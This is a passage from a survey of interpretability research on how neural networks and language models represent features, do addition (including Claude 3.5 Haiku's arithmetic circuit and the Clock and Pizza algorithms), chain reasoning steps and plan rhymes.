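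Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that later networks use. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together. To test this, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to Gao, all ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before. One replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

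The curve detector result does not necessarily contradict the toy models, because the two experiments gave the networks different problems. The five features in the toy model were unrelated, so the network could only drop them or overlap them. Curves at different angles are similar, so a network loses little by treating them as one. Whether a language model resembles the curve detectors or the toy model's pentagon depends on how many unrelated things it has to represent, and neither experiment can establish that number.

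For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit treats these two poles separately. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure. The same year, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

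Cammarata explains much of the remaining untidiness as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would conclude that the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The figure of 90 per cent depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. An audit that ignores weak activations will count one function, and a stricter audit might count three. Some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat". The audit tool did not detect this pattern because it only examined earlier text. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working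 hypothesis, and warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

### Testing the descriptions

Readers can find meaning in almost any list of examples, as the random networks showed, so a description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts something. Goodfire tested descriptions this way in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

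AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is rarely related to the neuron's subject. The researchers also replaced a neuron's output with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off, though only for strong activations. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

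Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into modes, which are sets of cases where the neuron works with the same other neurons for the same purpose. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They count a neuron's distinct computational roles, which can be few even when the texts that activate it look varied.

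### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, however varied the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to interpret these vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

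One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its inputs alone would make it a clear case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

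Researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is evidence against the older worry that each layer might have its own code.

The neuron for "John" is still very different from a variable. It is used for at least two unrelated facts, so switching it off to remove one would probably weaken the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The athlete program keeps Jordan's sport in one line, while in a language model the same fact depends on many neurons, even if a reader can make sense of each one.

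Even if its neurons are interpretable, a network still needs overlapping directions. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 neurons, and each adds a vector to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another. The claim that neurons are interpretable is about the neuron layers, and the residual stream can still contain a good deal of superposition.

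Legible neurons have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, without any training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

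### How many neurons each token needs

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, there might be too many for a reader to follow. Tigges and colleagues tested this by keeping only the most active neurons for each token and setting the rest to zero. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8 per cent, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that rise would lower the probability it typically gives the correct next token from about 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss also applies here, because the last few per cent of improvement in a strong model are the hardest to obtain.

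inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each one, they measured how many neurons it needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in three other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

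| Family | Size (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share measures how selective a model's neurons are, and by that measure larger models are more selective. But anyone explaining a complete prediction has to deal with the absolute number of neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they explained a single choice between two verb forms and held everything else at its average. The 286,000 neurons have to support any prediction the model might make next.

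The choice of model may also have made Goodfire's result look better. Tigges and colleagues did not cut neurons from one expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and needed 12 per cent when all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

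All these studies used models with public weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs, though some of the findings probably carry over.

### How much of a network this explains

Cammarata's essay drew strong reactions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

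Potts's criticism is stronger against the essay than against the work that followed. A few weeks later, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published measurements that other researchers can repeat on open models.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent appear to measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can name. Hilton means how much of a network's working anyone can explain, including how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Similarly, someone who knew what every variable in a large program held would still have to work out what the program did with them. Cammarata has acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

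Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. His team had already given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main aim, in favour of problems where it could measure progress directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to break networks down completely into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

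## Addition in a program, a small network and a language model

Researchers have come closest to fully reverse engineering networks that are very small and do a single task, and addition has become a standard choice. Programs and people add by methods that anyone can write down, so a reader can compare a network's steps with theirs, as well as the answers.

### Carrying the one

This program adds two numbers of equal length the way children learn to at school:

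```
def add(a, b):              # digits, ones first: 36 is [6, 3]
    digits, carry = [], 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        total = x + y + carry
        digits.append(total % 10)
        carry = total // 10
    return digits + [carry]
```

For 36 + 59, the loop first adds the ones digits, 6 and 9, to get 15. It stores the 5 and sets `carry` to 1. In the next column, it adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The result is [5, 9, 0], which is 095 backwards.

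A person adding on paper follows the same procedure, like the child in Marr's example. The procedure works for numbers of any length, including ones nobody has added before, because it treats every column the same way. People also use looser methods. Someone checking a bill might round 36 and 59 to 40 and 60 and expect a total a little under 100.

### A network that adds by rotation

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In addition modulo 113, you subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 = 37. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`.

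Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task. Each prompt consisted of two numbers and an equals sign. Every number had its own token, and nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

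The trained network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. Consecutive numbers are 3.2 degrees apart at *k* = 1, where the whole set goes round the circle once, and 127 degrees apart at *k* = 40, where it goes round 40 times.

The network then combines the two positions. If *x* and *y* are the angles of the two numbers, two identities from school trigonometry give the position of their sum:

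cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

At *k* = 1, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network uses the cosines of the two angles, 0.75 and −0.94, and their sines, −0.66 and 0.35, rather than the angles themselves. From these, the first identity gives −0.47, the cosine of 117.9 degrees.

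Finally, the network gives every candidate answer *c* a score, which adds up one cosine for each frequency it uses:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113. Both correspond to a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer gets less, but at a single frequency the difference can be tiny:

| Candidate for 100 + 50 | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 40 | Total |
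|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 102 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

The number 38 is right beside 37 on the circle at *k* = 1, so slight noise could make 38 score higher. At *k* = 40, it is far from 37, but 102 is beside 37. Only the correct answer, 37, scores high on both circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give 37 a score of 5 and 38 a score of −1.97. The closest rivals, 21 and 53, score 2.59.

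Nanda and colleagues tested this description against the network. A weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their outputs with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, apparently because the rest of the network's activity had been interfering. No language model has been explained this completely.

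### From memorising to adding

The network did not add this way at first. It soon got every training example right but failed on most pairs it had not seen, as a network does when it has memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The network learned the rule gradually, before its accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly jumped. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them in partly trained copies. They removed those frequencies from the scores and measured how much worse the network did on its training examples. During the first 1,400 passes it did hardly any worse, so it was relying on memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 removing them did more and more harm, even though the loss on unseen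 pairs stayed flat, so the network was building the circles while it still held the memorised answers. It lost those answers between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and its performance on unseen pairs jumped only then.

Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, caused the networks to switch from memorised answers to the circles. Both fit the training data, but the circles need smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched. Given enough training data, they learned to handle seen and unseen pairs at the same time.

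*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found signs of the method in networks that could not add. These networks had no attention, and some had trained on so many wrong answers that they scored 0.40 per cent. In each neuron, the weights for the two inputs and the output still formed waves, and the phase (starting point) of the output wave was the sum of the input waves' phases. Idealised networks built with those phases scored 95.8 per cent. They had clean waves that the originals lacked, so their score is better evidence of what information the original weights contained than of how close the originals were to adding correctly.

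*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that waves being able to represent modular addition doesn't explain why training finds them, and that earlier theory often assumed the waves it set out to explain. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) partly explains why training finds waves in two-layer networks. Several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its phases line up. The finished network then combines the neurons in something like a majority vote.

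So the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 have no special meaning for addition. A different random start would probably have produced other frequencies, just as different starting values of *w* and *b* led gradient descent to different models that both turned 2 into 6.

### Do similar networks learn the same method?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that minor design changes produced different algorithms. They gave the name Clock to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and Pizza to one they found themselves.

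A Pizza network averages the two positions instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The point halfway between them lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. The answer, 1 o'clock, is at twice that angle, 30 degrees. Every other pair that adds up to 1 o'clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide because it multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another.

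The Pizza fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected a Pizza network's scores to contain an extra factor:

Clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

Pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

The factor shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. In a network with attention fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Using one circle gave the right answer for only 33 per cent of pairs. Using three raised this to 91 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

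Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention from constant to fully learned. Networks with weak attention tended towards the Pizza and those with strong attention towards the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of deeper ones, passed a test for circular arrangements. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and the researchers left those cases for later study.

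That fits poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The test required the main patterns in the number vectors to match pure waves almost perfectly, so even an untidy circle would have failed it. But that strictness doesn't account for the networks that arranged the numbers in a line, so at least some networks add in ways that nobody had explained.

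Later work found that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they had seemed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that the inputs formed across each group. In both networks this was a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. In a network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, the inputs formed the surface of a doughnut.

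McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one general plan. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Many numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The circles work similarly, except that each gives an approximate answer. At *k* = 40, for example, the likely answers to 100 + 50 are 37 and its neighbours on that circle, which include 85 and 102.

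Their theory also explains why a network needs so few circles. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough modulo 113 for a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores lower than the right one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Six are enough for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks also grew only logarithmically with the modulus. The exceptions were networks with a single layer of neurons and no learned number vectors, which use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers.

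Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues give the example of a standard search procedure that a programmer can implement with either of two data structures, which produce quite different machine code. By that standard, the disc and the doughnut are two implementations of one plan. The details are still needed to work out which sums are hardest for a particular network. The dispute is mainly about how a network combines two positions into one, and it does not affect the circles in the network of Nanda and colleagues or the cosine scores at the end.

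### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with everything else. Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated the feature.

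The graph splits into parallel paths. On one, the model estimates the rough size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On another, the model works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The paths meet in features that promote 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

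Nothing in this graph resembles a carried 1, although the model described carrying one when asked about its method. The model doesn't need to carry because the rough path estimates the whole sum, tens and ones together. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is less than five away from the true answer, the closest such number is the right one. With an estimate of 92, 95 is 3 away and 85 is 7 away. An estimate that is off by more than five would give the wrong ten. The carry loop cannot make this error because it does not estimate.

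The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a table, and the researchers call such features lookup features. People also memorise the sums of single digits, but the network needs this intermediate step because a feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The totals for these two cases together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together, because the same four inputs take part. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Lookup features avoid this problem by detecting particular combinations, and later features can then collect all the combinations with the same result.

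The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activations of chosen features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiments support the separation into paths, but the 9 + 9 explanation may fit the 98 result partly by luck.

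The same lookup feature is active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature is active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The model combines features for the volume number with features for when the journal began, and the lookup feature for 6 and 9 supplies the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

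The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, just before the model predicted that an observation would end at minute 45. The observation had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. A programmer reuses code in the same way, by writing one function and calling it from many places. It is still unclear how the model recognises that a journal reference or a table requires addition.

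### A bag of heuristics

One traced sum is limited evidence about how language models do arithmetic in general. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token, and kept only those the model answered correctly.

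The researchers swapped in activations from other sums, one part of the model at a time, to find which parts mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. The neuron layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of those layers were enough for most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. For 226 − 68, each applicable rule slightly raises the score of 158, and some of the rules also raise the scores of many wrong answers. The model picks 158 because its score rises the most in total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules act independently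 and in no particular order.

The researchers classified a neuron as following a rule if the sums that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with the sums the rule covers. By this test, 91 per cent of the important neurons followed at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covered from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other sums. The model could still answer many of the sums the rule covered because other rules also applied to them. When the researchers switched off neurons from all the rules relevant to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number from irrelevant rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

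Across saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training, the rules accumulated gradually, with nothing like grokking. Even in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, removing the relevant rules ruined its answers. The rules still present at the end of training accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the rules contributed at each earlier stage. If the model ever relied mainly on another method, it stopped doing so before that earliest copy was saved.

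Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons' patterns, and they acknowledge that people tend to find the abstractions they already have. A neuron could also pass the overlap test without following its rule exactly. Tokenization may help explain why their models don't use column addition, which needs separate digits. Llama3 reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

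### Comparing centimetres with metres

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found similar rules of thumb in a task with an obvious exact method. To find whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a program would convert both to metres and compare 1.1 with 1.2. The researchers tested seven versions of the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, on lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

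The models did well when one quantity was much larger and became unreliable when the two were close. The logarithm of the ratio between the quantities measures how close they are, and it splits neatly into a part for the numbers and a part for the units:

log(110/1.2) + log(0.01/1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The negative result means that 1.2 m is slightly longer. A model that computed both parts accurately and added them would always be right, without converting the units. Sasaki and colleagues found that the models behaved as if they used much coarser versions of the two parts, such as which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, these two cues give opposite answers.

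The evidence is strongest for close comparisons. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact difference explained only 2 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, and the exact sizes of the two parts, taken separately, explained 6 per cent. Just the direction of each part explained 76 per cent. The model's errors on these questions are therefore fairly predictable, which they would not be if it converted the units correctly and then made random slips.

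The researchers also searched the model's activations for directions that carried the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. They replaced those parts of the activations with ones copied from other prompts and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. This worked better than doing the same with each quantity's size on a common scale. The common-scale version still did better than chance, so the model may also represent something about the converted sizes. The study compared a limited set of possible explanations and did not trace a full circuit. It also covered only short, immediate answers, and a model that writes out its working could convert the units in its text.

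### Circles in language models

Other evidence suggests that language models add using the same kind of circles as the small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent a number by its size and its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. These form a helix, like a coiled spring. On the circle with 10 steps, a number's position depends only on its last digit. When the researchers kept only the part of the activations that fitted this description, the models retained much of their ability to add.

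For 36 + 59, the circle with 10 steps puts 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with 100 steps, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this as a form of the Clock. The language model differs from the small network mainly in which circles it uses. Modulo 113, no frequency is better than another, but people write numbers in decimal, so keeping track of tens and hundreds is useful for a model that learns from text.

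This general method conflicts less than it seems to with the large collection of rules in the bag of heuristics, because the two accounts describe different parts of the process. The circles describe how the model represents numbers, and the rules describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron can implement such a rule using the circular representation. On the circle with 10 steps, a cosine wave that peaks at numbers ending in 6 has a value of 1 there and 0.81 at numbers ending in 5 or 7. A neuron that takes this wave as input and is active only above 0.9 detects exactly the numbers ending in 6.

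The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit both descriptions. The last-digit path does what the circle with 10 steps would do, and the rough path uses the number's size. Anthropic's researchers regard the features in these paths as high- and low-precision versions of the method Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, and also as heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues found.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier evidence that language models use waves to add, but consider the waves only part of a more complicated mechanism. Haiku also has features for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which do not correspond to a position on any of the four circles. Comparing two lengths does not require adding them, so a model could use rough cues to compare lengths and still have accurate circles for sums.

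A model that rotated positions accurately should fail on different sums from one with patchy rules, so mistakes would be a good test. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected fewer rules to apply to the sums it got wrong, but on average more did. Together, those rules promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly, but the difference is too small to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

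## Intermediate steps, plans and world models in language models

The parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic run side by side and meet at the answer. Other questions need steps in sequence, because the result of one step is the input to the next. A programmer would use an intermediate variable:

```
state = state_of["Dallas"]      # "Texas"
answer = capital_of[state]      # "Austin"
```

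Researchers have found activations in language models that play a role similar to that of a variable like `state`, though nobody wrote such a variable into the models. They have also found activations that represent words a model has yet to write, and others that represent the positions of pieces on a board that was never shown in its input.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed for this prompt contains two routes to the answer. On the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital, which the word "capital" activates, to promote "Austin". On the shorter route, the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly, as they might if the model had memorised the answer from similar sentences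 in its training data. A program would normally use only one of these methods, but in a network both can raise the score of the same word.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

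The researchers then tried changing only the intermediate step. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find which features represented California. Then they ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin remained, so the intermediate step must have influenced this answer more than the shortcut did.

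A programmer could do the same by pausing the program after its first line and setting `state` to "California". Any other state in the program's table would be just as easy to substitute. In the model, some replacements needed a stronger intervention, particularly places that are not US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of a replacement model. Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same groups that the Anthropic team had found. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. For the Dallas question, the state would be "Texas", the result of the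 first step.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to compose a line of verse word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the word "rabbit", which ends the second line of a rhyming couplet, back to the line break before that line. At that token, features for the sound of "grab it", the end of the first line, activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The model could use these activations at every later token through attention.

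The planned word also affected the words before it. The rabbit features promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped to produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", words unrelated to the poems, at the line break, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, such interventions had an effect only at the line break.

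The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned words for which the replacement model lacked features.

"Planning" can suggest deliberation, so the term needs a definition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions. A model's representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word and also to write text that prepares for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". That alone would not be planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was. The rabbit features meet both conditions.

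### Do other models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed, but multiplying their planning features by five greatly improved their answers.

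The same models planned much less in couplets. The larger ones represented the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line, but they wrote most of the second line without using it. Near the end of that line, other features directed attention back to the first line to retrieve the sound. When the researchers substituted a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words did.

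Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, after testing 23 open models, the smallest with a billion weights. They took the difference between a model's average activations at the ends of lines rhyming with "pain" and with "sick", and added a multiple of it at a single token of a new poem. In every model, this could change the rhyme when added at the last word of the first line. They also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line already favored that rhyme to some extent.

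The two studies disagree partly because it is hard to separate a plan from the instruction to rhyme. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing its activations may only give the model a different word to rhyme with. A line break has no sound of its own, so an effect from changing the activations there is better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

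A probe can detect information in a model's activations without showing whether the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the larger models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, and five attention heads carried most of the information to the line break. The other models, including one with 70 billion weights, almost never switched. Their activations at the line break contained the rhyme, but the models took it directly from the last word before the break.

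Not every capable model therefore learns to plan at the line break as Haiku does. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training puts little pressure on models to learn this. During pretraining, a model that fails to choose "an" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text when it predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because a model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

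### What attribution graphs leave out

The researchers chose the Dallas and rabbit examples from the quarter or so of prompts on which attribution graphs had worked well. On other prompts, the substitute neuron layers or the fixed attention can hide the most interesting part of a computation.

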